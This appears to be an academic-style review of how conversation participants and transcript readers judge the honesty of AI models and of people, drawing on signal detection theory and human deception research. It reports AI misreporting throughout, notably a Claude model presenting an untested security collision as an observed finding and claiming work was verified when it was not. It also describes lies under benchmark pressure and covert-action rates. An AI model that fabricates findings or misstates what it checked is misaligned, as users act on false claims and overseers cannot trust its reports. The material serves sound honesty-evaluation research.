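# Third-party observers and direct interlocutors as judges of model honesty

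## Who judges, and how accuracy is measured

People judge the honesty of AI language models either as interlocutors, who form a view while talking with the model, or as third-party observers, who watch or read someone else's conversation with it. Developers rely on both. Users rate the answers they get, testers question models before release, and reviewers, some of them AI systems, read the logs afterwards. Psychologists have studied the same contrast in human lying for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The subject matters in practice because models do produce misleading statements. Colliander (2026) reported in *Avslöjandet* that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour, which included fabricated data and hidden mistakes.

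A published exchange illustrates what each position offers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included it in the June 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests) for Claude Mythos 5. Claude was helping a user test a new credential-storage feature for bugs and write up the findings. It opened a test session to check whether stored credentials with the same name could collide, but did nothing in it. Its report still presented the collision as a finding. Claude wrote that it was "indeterminate" which stored value the system would use, and that one customer's requests could go through on another customer's credentials. Sixty turns later, the user asked whether there was any proof. Claude checked the session, found "zero events" in it, and conceded that "indeterminate" had implied an observation that nobody had made.

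Before asking, the user knew what the report claimed and suspected that it rested on a generous interpretation. An examiner, someone who asks questions to test honesty, would have known no more about the session at that point but, having come to check, might have demanded the log at once. A transcript reader, an observer who has only the written record, sees the claim, the challenge and the admission together. That reader knows more than the user did for most of the conversation, but only because the user asked the question that brought out the decisive fact. If the transcript ended just before that question, the reader would have a confidently stated security finding and, without the session log, no way to check it.

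### Three differences between the roles

One difference between the user and the transcript reader is that the user is the target of the message, the person whose beliefs it is meant to change and who usually bears the consequences. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude told a user that a rebuilt revenue report was "verified end-to-end" when it had run only offline checks. The user ran the report immediately and it failed. A target has reason to act on a statement, and doing so can test whether it is true. But interlocutors are not always targets. When someone has a model draft a misleading press release, that person isn't misled. The targets are the people who later read the release, and they never interact with the model.

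A judge can be the target of a lie without controlling the questions. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot, 2024), people played an online card game in which a computer picked a red or blue card for each player and the player reported its colour. Players won a point if they reported blue when their opponent reported red, so those who drew red had a reason to lie. Each player then rated the opponent's honesty. The players were targets, since a false report could lose them points that counted towards a cash bonus, but they could not ask questions because the opponents' reports came from earlier participants. Ordinary chatbot users, by contrast, have full control of the questions but give little thought to using them to test anything.

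Observers can also have more time and more access to records than the person in the conversation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's reasoning and actions for signs of cheating. The person in the conversation may never see this material. AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases.

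None of these advantages is inherent to a role. An auditor can give the user the log, let a transcript reader send follow-up questions, or stop an examiner after five minutes. If interlocutors and observers perform differently in an experiment, any of the three advantages that the experimenters allowed to vary could be the cause. A yoked design, in which observers judge the same conversations as the interlocutors, holds the words constant, but a difference in performance could still come from being addressed or from having chosen the questions.

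### Honesty, accuracy and deception

An honest speaker can be wrong, so a judge of honesty needs to know what the speaker believes as well as what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures models' honesty separately from their accuracy. Each test item concerns a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. The researchers put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement about it and record what the model says. Separately, they ask about it three times without any pressure, adding two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The model lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement as true. It is inaccurate when its belief differs from the facts. The researchers do not count a lie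 if the model evades the question under pressure or shows no consistent belief.

Among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Ranking the models by a test of factual knowledge would have tended to place the less honest ones higher.

MASK has limits that matter for anyone who borrows its definitions. Ren and colleagues do not measure intent; they write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody. They also count only explicit falsehoods, not cases where a model withholds something true. Honesty in the fuller sense means saying what one believes and not trying to create false beliefs. Trying to create them is deception, even if everything the speaker says is true.

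*Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) notes that there is no agreed definition of honesty for a model. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as the capacity to state both what the model believes and what is factually accurate. Under that definition, an innocent mistake counts against honesty. This would bias any comparison of judges in favor of transcript readers, because a reader with an hour and a search engine will catch more mistakes than a user in mid-conversation and would get credit for detecting dishonesty.

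Uncertainty also makes honesty harder to judge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that when a speaker gives some probability to several answers, a question can be read in several ways. It can be a request for the answer the speaker believes, if there is one, or for the speaker's degree of confidence in each. Claude's collision report is an example. Claude could have honestly reported that a collision looked possible and that nobody had tested for it.

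The report was certainly misleading, but it is unclear from the exchange whether it was dishonest in the strict sense. The empty session proves that the implied observation never took place. The security flaw may still have been real, and it is unclear whether Claude had any representation of the test as not having been run when it wrote the report. Claude later said that the word was doing "dishonest work", but it was replying to a sceptical user, and models tend to agree with users.

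### Why the right answer is hard to establish

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need conversations that they already know to be honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such conversations are scarce. Their paper is about automated detectors, but scoring human judges requires the same kind of conversations.

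The best-known problem that Smith and colleagues raise is role-play. In one MASK item, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and gaze. MASK's scoring counts this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, any more than an actor is. When they asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher. A model's recognition that it may be under test, called evaluation awareness, is a problem for audits generally. Smith and colleagues concede that asking the question may itself draw the model's attention to the prompt's artificiality.

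A false answer can also be an awkward way of following instructions. In another test, the user said they planned to build a biological weapon, asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and demanded a single-letter answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and explained in the same reply that it was trying to disrupt the plan. A judge who saw only the letter would record a lie or a mistake, but the whole reply looks more like a clumsy refusal.

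Some prompts seem to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and then found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" was false but honest. This is a problem for any method, including MASK's, that elicits a belief in one context and assumes it persists in the next.

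Finally, behaviour that looks deceptive may be only a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door in order to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors, whereas a poker player who bluffs is acting on a view of what the opponent thinks. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, and these models are probably acting on reflex too. One way to tell is to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes with it, for example whether the dog stops whining when its owner is plainly sceptical.

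Smith and colleagues write that asking a model about a proposition in several phrasings is often enough to establish what it believes, but a model that is keeping up a lie may keep it up under questioning too. Questioning is therefore least reliable in the cases that matter most to an examiner. Reading the model's written reasoning helps when the reasoning states an intention to deceive, but an examiner who uses the reasoning as ground truth will label every deception the model did not write out as honest.

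Looking inside the model does not yet remove the difficulty. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing. A standard probe averaged 0.69, but scored 0.37 on one part of MASK, worse than guessing. Picking the best probe for each collection after the fact raised the average to 0.80, which suggests that "deception" covers several different things. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

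Critics raise a milder form of the same objection to studies of human lying, saying that a person who lies on instruction is only following instructions. In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) had 51 adults fill in an opinion survey and later argue, on cue, for their real opinion or its opposite. They answer the critics that the listeners had not agreed to the lie and stood to lose by believing it. This reply partly applies to models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model is more likely than its recent predecessors to state a known falsehood when a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it) tells it to and it expects little harm. Even though the model is obeying the company that deployed it, a user who never saw the instruction is still being told a falsehood. The survey does not carry over to models, because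 a person told to argue against a smoking ban still holds the opinion they recorded an hour earlier, and nobody can assume the same of a model.

The most reliable labels come from a model's actions. Smith and colleagues note that a model does little except talk in a pure chat setting, so when two of its statements conflict, there may be no way to tell which one reflects its belief. An agent that runs tests and edits files also leaves a record of what it did. The zero events in Claude's session are evidence that further conversation could not supply.

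### Scoring a judge

Suppose the labels are sound. The obvious score is the percentage of statements that a judge classifies correctly, and it mixes two things: how well the judge tells lies from truths, and how ready the judge is to say "lie". Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates them. A hit is a lie that the judge calls a lie. A false alarm is a truth that the judge calls a lie. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

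d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A judge who cannot tell lies from truths has a d′ of zero, however suspicious or trusting that judge may be.

We can model each statement as giving the judge some amount of evidence of lying. This amount averages 0 for truths and d′ for lies, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The judge says "lie" when the evidence exceeds a response threshold. A high threshold produces truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are.

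Two hypothetical judges both have a d′ of 0.5. The neutral judge sets the threshold for calling a statement a lie at 0.25, midway between the averages for truths and lies, while the trusting judge sets it at 0.75.

| | Neutral judge | Trusting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 60% | 40% |
| Truths wrongly flagged | 40% | 23% |
| Correct overall, half the statements lies | 60% | 59% |
| Correct overall, 5% of the statements lies | 60% | 75% |
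| Lies missed per 1,000 statements, 5% lies | 20 | 30 |
| Truths flagged per 1,000 statements, 5% lies | 380 | 219 |

When lies and truths are equally common, the judges score about the same. When only one statement in twenty is a lie, the trusting judge scores 15 percentage points higher but misses 50% more lies. The base rate, the share of statements that are deceptive, explains the difference. When 95% of statements are truthful, percent correct depends almost entirely on not calling truths lies. A judge who never says "lie" would score 95% and catch no lies. For a judge with a d′ of 0.5, this is effectively the best strategy for maximizing percent correct, because the ideal threshold for calling a statement a lie is so high that almost no statement would reach it.

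In the first experiment by Zheng and colleagues, about a quarter of the reports that players saw were lies. Players caught 44.2% of the lies and wrongly suspected 20.2% of the honest reports. They were therefore right about 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by calling every report honest. Yet they clearly had some ability to tell lies from truths, with an average d′ of 0.94. Wright and colleagues cite an average of 54% correct for human lie detection, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2 for a neutral judge.

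A base rate of 5% is a plausible order of magnitude for models, at least under test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports covert action rates of 5.12% for OpenAI's o3 and 2.46% for GPT-5, both models from 2025, and 28.36% for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5. In everyday work, the rate depends on what counts as dishonesty. Anthropic's sample of 886 uses of Mythos 5 contained 41 cases of a guess stated as fact, 16 of work reported as done or verified when it wasn't, and 3 of invented details like the collision finding. Claude identified these cases by reading the transcripts, so the base rate also depends on a transcript reader's judgment and leaves out any cases Claude missed.

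Thresholds also move easily, which is a good reason to measure them. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), researchers gave AI judges material on truth-default theory, which holds that people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. The judges generally became more likely to call messages truthful, whether or not they were true. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses shifts in threshold to test the method. Researchers asked models to tell AI-written texts from human ones, and told them that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts were AI-written. If signal detection theory describes the judges properly, changing the stated percentage should shift the threshold but not d′.

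The sign of the criterion c, the usual threshold measure, is easy to misread when comparing studies. The criterion is minus one half of the sum of the z-scores for the hit and false-alarm rates. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* counts lies caught as hits, so a positive c means truth bias. Wright and colleagues give the same formula but describe the sign the opposite way, although their own players leaned towards "lie" and averaged −0.086, which fits the first interpretation.

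If the trusting judge is a user in conversation and the neutral judge is a transcript reader, the two would have the same percent correct on a balanced set of statements. On a realistic set, the user would score well above the reader, even though the reader discriminates just as well and catches more of the lies. Percent correct alone therefore cannot rank the two roles. A fair comparison needs each judge's hit rate and false alarm rate, and the base rate. Even then, the choice between them depends on how the harm of missing a lie compares with the harm of flagging an honest statement. At a base rate of 5%, the reader flags about 16 more honest statements than the user for every extra lie caught.

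## Theories of why taking part in a conversation changes judgement

The trusting user and the neutral transcript reader are hypothetical, but theories of human deception give reason to expect real people to differ in roughly that way. The best-known theories agree that people taking part in a conversation will often believe too readily. They disagree about whether taking part also lowers d′, which would make participants worse at telling lies from truths as well as less willing to say "lie".

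### Interpersonal deception theory

Buller and Burgoon tried to explain deception between people talking to each other in *Interpersonal Deception Theory* (1996). In many earlier experiments, speakers had lied without interruption to a panel of judges or a camera. A liar in conversation, by contrast, can see how the listener reacts to the lie.

The theory starts from the work a deceiver has to do. *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* (Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a detainee who tells a border agent that he did not know about the weapons in the false bottom of his truck. Choosing those words is information management, crossing his arms so that he won't fidget is behaviour management, and holding the agent's gaze to look honest is image management. He may still show involuntary signs, such as blushing at a pointed question, but the theory does not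 assume that every liar does.

Anyone listening in a conversation has to follow what the other person is saying, plan a reply, take turns and look interested, and these tasks compete with checking whether the story is plausible. *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* (Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, 2001) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who wants her supervisor to accept a false statement. She is more likely to succeed if she makes it during a two-way conversation than in an uninterrupted report, when the supervisor has little to do but listen.

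Conversation also builds rapport. People who talk together come to feel more alike and more trusting, and they fall into a shared rhythm of nods, pauses and matching postures. This rapport makes listeners more inclined to believe what they hear. The shared rhythm also helps liars, because it takes little effort to keep up and makes them look normal. Listeners sometimes help build the lie themselves by supplying plausible explanations for gaps in the story.

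Listeners who become suspicious tend to show it. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues (1995) made some interviewers suspicious of the people they were interviewing. The interviewees noticed the suspicion in the interviewers' nonverbal behaviour and changed their own behaviour in response. A liar who notices doubt can add a detail, drop a weak claim or try to seem relaxed. According to interpersonal deception theory, liars may start shakily because conversation is demanding for them too, but their performance should improve as they go along.

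Buller and Burgoon set out their theory in 18 propositions, some of which concern interactivity. An exchange is more interactive when both people take part, respond to what the other has just said, shape where the conversation goes, and reply at once. Burgoon and colleagues' interactivity principle is that these features systematically change how people communicate and with what results. According to the propositions, interactivity raises both sides' initial expectations of honesty (proposition 5), raises the credibility that listeners give to speakers (proposition 10), and lowers listeners' accuracy in detecting deception (proposition 11). A participant is in a more interactive position than somebody watching the same conversation, so the theory predicts that the participant will trust the speaker more and detect deception less accurately.

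This holds only if other things are equal. According to Proposition 11, listeners are also more accurate when they know the speaker's habits and the facts under discussion. A participant who has worked with the speaker for ten years might well do better than a stranger watching on video.

The prediction also combines two kinds of effect that experiments need to separate. When a liar adapts to feedback, everyone who witnesses the conversation sees the improved performance, including people who later read the transcript. Mental load, rapport and raised expectations affect only the participant. In a yoked design, the liar's adaptation should therefore make honesty harder to judge for both participants and observers, and will not by itself produce a gap between them. To measure adaptation, researchers need a different comparison, such as dialogue against monologue. Burgoon, Buller and Floyd made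 that comparison with 64 students, and the results mostly favoured the theory.

### The 1996 dispute

The psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues Ansfield and Bell published a critical appraisal of the theory the same year it appeared. A central complaint was that the theory listed relationships without explaining why they held. Buller and Burgoon replied with an article on the nature of theory building and whether their work qualified as a theory.

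The critics' objections have some basis in the propositions. Under proposition 11, accuracy falls as interactivity rises, but the proposition leaves open how much of the fall is due to the listener's mental load, to rapport and to the liar's adaptation. Other propositions seem to conflict. Interactivity raises expectations of honesty, and under proposition 6 a deceiver who faces high expectations worries less about detection and does less strategic work. Yet under proposition 4, deceivers do more strategic work in interactive settings. The two are compatible if proposition 6 describes the start of a conversation and proposition 4 its later course, as their wording suggests. But the theory does not specify when the first stage ends, so it could fit a wide range of results.

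There was also little evidence at the time. In 2001, Burgoon and colleagues described their experiment as the first direct test of the interactivity principle on the speaker's side of the conversation. They also explained the mechanisms more fully, linking the liar's advantage to rapport and better control over the message. This partly answers the complaint about explanation.

The argument over theory building reflected a disagreement about what lying is like. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) summarizes the view DePaulo's group preferred, which is that most lies are small and told on the spur of the moment, to avoid embarrassment or make a good impression, and that people feel little guilt about them. Some are so customary that they take less effort than a carefully truthful answer. If that is right, ordinary liars have few signs to hide and little to control beyond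 what everyone controls around other people. Listeners believe such lies largely out of politeness.

The theory is still used and still criticized. *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a 2021 review, credits it with taking the interaction between speaker and listener seriously where most research had not, but also describes it as controversial.

### The cost of calling someone a liar

Bond and DePaulo then proposed their own explanation, based on a double standard. People are practical about their own lies, which they think of as tact, exaggeration or leaving things out, but moralistic about other people's. College students rated being a liar lowest of 555 personality traits. People also tend to assume that an honest person always acts honestly, so calling one statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar. Bond and DePaulo argue that people are reluctant to imply this about someone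 they have just been talking to.

The double standard also leads people to expect liars to look ashamed, fidget and avert their eyes. Most liars feel little torment and do not behave this way, while an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved may. This expectation misleads observers as much as participants, so it gives no reason to think either group discriminates better between lies and truth. The two groups do differ in their reluctance to accuse, but that should affect only the response threshold.

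Signal detection theory can put numbers on that reluctance. Suppose that lies and truths are equally common and that a judge wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible. The best threshold is then

threshold = d′/2 + ln(k)/d′,

where k is the cost of wrongly calling a truth a lie, divided by the cost of missing a lie. If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1, and a judge with a d′ of 0.5 should set the threshold at 0.25. If a false accusation is 28% worse than being fooled, the threshold rises to about 0.75. These are the thresholds of the neutral and the trusting judge. When the evidence is weak, as it usually is with lies, even a mild dislike of accusing people is enough to turn one into the other.

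In a related proposal, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) suggest that people can register a lie accurately without being conscious of it, and that they become aware of it only when being deceived would harm them more than showing distrust would. An observer doesn't have to show distrust to anyone, so being suspicious does the observer almost no harm. If the proposal is right, observers should become aware of lies that participants register only unconsciously, and their explicit verdicts should be more accurate as well as more suspicious.

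One difficulty for the double-standard account is that participants in experiments usually give their verdict privately, on a form, so they don't have to accuse anyone to their face. For the account to hold, people must be reluctant even to *think* of a partner as a liar, which is a stronger claim and hard to distinguish from the effects of rapport. Bond and DePaulo do not present their review as a test of the double standard, which they consider too obvious to need one. It is fairly obvious that people judge others' lies more harshly than their own, but less obvious that this is why they believe their conversation partners.

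The evidence on professional judges does not help much either. Bond and DePaulo point out that police officers, auditors and other experts are more sceptical than students, and suggest that this is because the experts are judging outsiders rather than peers. But the experts may instead be more sceptical because their jobs have taught them to expect lies. In studies where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, experts judged 54% true and non-experts 56%, a small difference that was not statistically significant.

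### Truth-default theory

Levine's (2014) *Truth-Default Theory* also starts from trust, but treats it as a sensible default rather than a courtesy or a weakness, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would hardly work if listeners had to verify everything. So people believe what they hear unless something makes them doubt it.

Listeners believe speakers by default, without weighing the evidence, because the possibility of a lie never occurs to them. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), Levine illustrates this with research assistants who pose as ordinary participants in experiments. Like a judge who never says "lie", real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero, far below the usual 54%.

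People abandon the default of belief only after a trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts known facts, or a warning from somebody else. A researcher's request to rate a speaker's honesty is also a trigger. Even then, people still lean towards belief. On the web page *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recounts an early experiment in which even highly suspicious participants judged too many statements true. Levine first attributed this to lazy thinking but later came to see it as useful.

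Once people are suspicious, their accuracy depends on what they pay attention to. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) distinguishes cues, specific behaviours that an observer can count or time, from demeanour, the overall impression a person gives. Levine thinks both are poor guides. Some people lie smoothly, and some honest people come across badly. For instance, Levine has no visual memory and so could not give a visually detailed account of an event that really happened.

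Content, meaning what the person claims, is more useful, provided the judge knows enough about the context to assess it. Levine gives the example of a study that reported 36% accuracy in lie detection. An outsider would see only a poor score, but someone who knows the field would see that it is three standard deviations below the average of earlier studies and wonder whether it can be right. Similarly, checking whether the details of a story fit what is already known can expose a lie, while counting them reveals little. Levine therefore advises interviewers to investigate first and then ask questions whose answers they can check.

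On this theory, taking part in a conversation does not by itself make someone a better or worse judge of honesty. Participants can ask a diagnostic question, one that honest and deceptive speakers tend to answer differently, but they won't think to ask it unless they already have doubts. Observers cannot ask questions but may know more about the background. An informed interviewer should therefore do better than an uninformed observer, and an observer who is looking for lies should catch more of them than a participant who has no reason to look.

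Asking participants whether their partner lied makes them more doubtful, so experiments that use this question probably understate how trusting people are in ordinary conversation. This skews comparisons between interlocutors and observers. Outside the laboratory, the comparison is skewed the other way, because a reviewer may have been hired to think about deception, whereas nobody has asked the ordinary chatbot user to do so.

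Levine expects suspicion to shift the threshold but not d′, so suspicious people should catch more lies, doubt more truths, and be about as accurate overall. Mariëlle Stel and colleagues instead found that distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in their first experiment and 2.09 in their second. In the first experiment, participants who had been led to trust rated liars as more deceitful, by 1.07 standard deviations. Stel and colleagues attributed the reversal partly to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine replies that cues such as averted eyes are useless rather than misleading, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it. Levine thinks an unusual set of speakers is a more likely explanation. That seems right for an effect this large, though it doesn't rule out a smaller effect of distrust.

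In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) point to a different explanation of trust. According to adaptive lie detector theory, people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess that a statement is true, because most communication is honest. If so, belief is a judgement about probabilities and should change with the stated base rate. Transcript readers and participants should both become more suspicious of every conversation in a batch when they learn that half of them contain lies.

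### What carries over to conversations with a model

All of these theories are about people, and most of what follows is inference. Even extending them from speech to text is open to dispute. Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues hold that the principles of interpersonal deception theory apply to email and other electronic exchanges. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* describes the theory as largely a face-to-face one that still needs to take account of online communication.

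Adaptation to feedback seems the most likely of its mechanisms to carry over to models. A model's reply depends on everything the user has typed, and a sceptical question shows suspicion as plainly as a frown does. But the model receives only text, so an examiner who words questions neutrally can hide doubts that a face-to-face interviewer might reveal without meaning to. Adaptation can also favour honesty, as when the user's request for proof led to Claude's admission about the security finding. A sycophantic model, though, might respond to doubt by withdrawing a true claim. In each case, a transcript reader gets the same adapted answers but can also see which of the user's remarks came before them.

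The mental load explanation should apply only partly to chatbot users. They don't have to control their facial expressions or reply within a second or two, and they can scroll up and reread. But they are often in the middle of a task, and debugging code leaves little attention for asking whether the model really ran the tests. Text also gives the speaker time to prepare. Burgoon and colleagues warn in the Air Force report that a deceiver who can plan and edit a message before sending it may put the recipient at a further disadvantage. Models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer have a similar opportunity.

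Users and models could still build rapport through friendliness, agreement and a matching style of writing, but not through shared posture and gesture. Users ought to be less reluctant to accuse a model of lying than a person, since the accusation doesn't insult anyone or endanger a friendship. This difference can be used to test the double-standard account. If users trust models more than transcript readers do, and the gap is as wide as it is with human partners, reluctance to accuse is probably not the main reason. Users may also trust models for reasons unrelated to conversation. The Air Force report cites research suggesting that people place too much trust in information that arrives by computer, a tendency that would affect readers as well as users.

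A language model gives no bodily cues, but judges of human lies seem to lose little without them. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people distinguished lies from truths better with transcripts than with silent video, and about as well with transcripts as with audio, with or without video. Text can still convey demeanour, however. A model that writes in the same fluent, confident style whether or not it has checked its facts resembles Levine's smooth liars, and a judge who goes by tone will make the same mistakes with it.

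Truth-default theory needs the least adjustment to apply to text, because motives, contradictions and checkable claims can all appear in writing. The last column of the table is inference.

| Theory | Trust | Discrimination (d′) | With a model, in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal deception theory | Higher for participants than for observers | Lower for participants, other things equal | Adaptation remains; rapport and mental load probably weaken |
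| Double-standard account | Higher for participants, who are reluctant to accuse | No difference between the roles | The difference in trust should shrink |
| Truth-default theory | High in either role until something triggers doubt | Depends on content, context and questions, not on the role | Largely unchanged |

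## Experiments comparing participants with observers of human lies

Since at least 1991, researchers have tested these predictions by asking participants in a conversation and observers of it to judge the same speakers. As predicted, participants trust speakers more than observers do. It is much less clear that participants are worse at telling lies from truths, and the best-controlled comparisons show little evidence that they are.

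### Interviewers, listeners and people watching on tape

Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker reported an early yoked experiment in *The Inferiority of Conversational Participants as Deception Detectors* (1991). Interviewers questioned people who either lied or told the truth, and fifty observers each watched two of the interviews on videotape. The interviewers judged the interviewees more truthful than the observers did and were less accurate.

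Observers and interviewers also relied on different cues. When the judges did not know that the experiment involved deception, observers relied on more accurate cues than interviewers did. When the judges did know, interviewers relied on inaccurate facial cues and observers on inaccurate vocal ones.

According to Hartwig's *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), the interviewers in this and similar experiments had to follow a script. Unlike most interlocutors, they couldn't follow up an answer that sounded odd, but they still had to give some of their attention to keeping the conversation going. Observers of a scripted interview lose nothing by being outside the room, since the interviewer can't ask their own questions either. The experiment therefore tests the disadvantages of taking part without its main possible benefit.

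The 2001 experiment by Burgoon and colleagues varied the format of the conversation rather than the judge's role. Each of 64 students had a partner, who was a friend in half the pairs and a stranger in the rest. One student in each pair answered questions from a set of cards, for instance about a recent mistake or the most unpleasant job they had ever done. A coloured number in the corner of a card was a secret instruction to tell less than the whole truth, by any means the speaker chose. In the dialogue condition the partner could ask questions and comment, while in the monologue condition the speaker went through all the cards without interruption. The partner was the target of the lies in both conditions.

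Dialogue seemed to help the liars. On a seven-point scale covering how complete, clear and fluent the answers were, listeners to monologues gave honest answers 5.03 and deceptive ones 4.57, a difference they could have used to detect lies. In dialogue there was almost no difference, with scores of 5.27 and 5.26.

The results on accuracy are weaker. Speakers and listeners both rated the truthfulness of the speakers' answers from 0 to 10, and the listener's error was the gap between the two ratings. Errors were largest when speakers began by lying in dialogue, as the theory predicts, but neither effect involving dialogue was significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.077 and p = 0.093). Speakers in dialogue also seem to have lied less thoroughly. They rated their honest and deceptive answers 6.05 points apart, compared with 7.65 in monologue, although this difference was not significant either. Burgoon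 and colleagues call the evidence equivocal on whether dialogue gave liars a growing advantage over time.

A more basic problem is that the error score mixes trust with the ability to tell lies from truth. Speakers rated their honest answers 9.62 for truthfulness on average and their deceptive answers 2.35. A listener who could not tell the two apart and rated every answer 8 would be off by about 1.6 points on the honest answers and 5.7 on the deceptive ones. The real listeners' average errors were similar, ranging from 1.4 to 2.5 points on honest answers and from 4.6 to 6.0 on deceptive ones. These listeners may well have had some ability to detect lies, but the error score can't be used to measure it, and larger errors about lies told in dialogue could simply mean that dialogue made listeners more trusting.

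The listeners also watched a recording of two of the answers before filling in their questionnaires. If the effort of conversation makes people miss things, the recording gave the listeners a chance to notice some of what they had missed, so the experiment may understate that effect.

Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit*, compared participants with observers directly. Participants judged the speakers' performance more leniently and detected deception less accurately than observers did, which the researchers took as strong support for interpersonal deception theory. This result may not be independent of the 2001 experiment. Burgoon and colleagues mention that Ramirez, Dunbar and Burgoon had already used the conversations from that experiment to compare participants with observers. If the 2003 article reports that comparison, it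 adds a new set of judges for the same lies.

### Police officers in both roles

In an experiment published in 2004, Hartwig and colleagues had thirty Swedish police officers, with an average of almost 22 years in the job, each interrogate a student who either had or had not taken part in a staged drug deal. The officers had no script and could ask whatever they liked. Each also watched a video of an interrogation by one of the others, and they had a case file and a map of the area to work from. The researchers expected the officers to beat chance in both roles and to do better as observers.

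The officers were right 56.7% of the time both as interrogators and as observers, which was not significantly better than chance. Each of the thirty officers gave one verdict in each role, so 17 of the 30 verdicts in each role were correct. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%, so the identical scores are not good evidence that the roles are equal. They do count against the idea that experienced questioners gain a large advantage just by being free to choose their questions.

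One reason may be that the officers' questions did not help distinguish liars from truth-tellers. The interrogations differed greatly in the number and type of questions, how much the officer talked and how often the officer interrupted. Hartwig suggests that experience had not taught the officers to ask questions that gave them a basis for judging suspects. If so, interrogators and observers were judging the same uninformative answers. It remains open whether better questions would make their judgments differ.

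In an earlier Swedish experiment, twelve students who had seen a staged event lied about it and twelve told the truth. An interrogator questioned each student three times over 11 days, and six observers per student watched on video. Both the interrogators and the observers were poor at telling the liars from the truth-tellers, and the interrogators tended strongly to believe the students. Observers who watched all three interrogations did no better than observers who watched one. But observers who gave a verdict after the first interrogation, and another after watching the other two, improved significantly. This weakly suggests that reviewers gain more from returning to an earlier verdict than from more material alone.

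### The 2006 meta-analysis

Bond and DePaulo pooled the results of 206 documents, dating from 1941 to 2005, in which 24,483 judges assessed the honesty of 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people judged one statement from each of 16 speakers. Each statement lasted just under a minute and was usually shown on video with sound. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the speakers, had training in lie detection, or used aids such as a polygraph.

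On average, the judges were right about 54% of the time. They correctly accepted 61% of truths and correctly rejected just under 48% of lies, with an average d′ of 0.24. No group of judges averaged above 73% accuracy. After removing sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated that average accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. The share of statements that judges called true varied almost twice as much, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, and had practically no correlation with accuracy (−0.008).

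In experiments that varied whether the judge was the speaker's conversation partner or a third-party observer, Bond and DePaulo found no statistically significant difference in how well the two told lies from truths. The average d was 0.29 for partners and 0.21 for observers, where d is the gap between the average verdicts on truths and lies, measured in standard deviations. (This d is not the same as d′, partly because its unit usually comes from how much the judges differ from each other.) Bond and DePaulo report 11 such experiments in their text but 10 in their table.

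The table shows an advantage for partners of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.18, whereas interpersonal deception theory predicts that partners should do worse. Taken at face value, the interval almost rules out partners being worse at detecting lies. But it is probably too narrow, because the method behind it treats the experiments as measuring one common effect, and they used different speakers, lies and procedures. A safer conclusion is that these experiments offer no support for a deficit.

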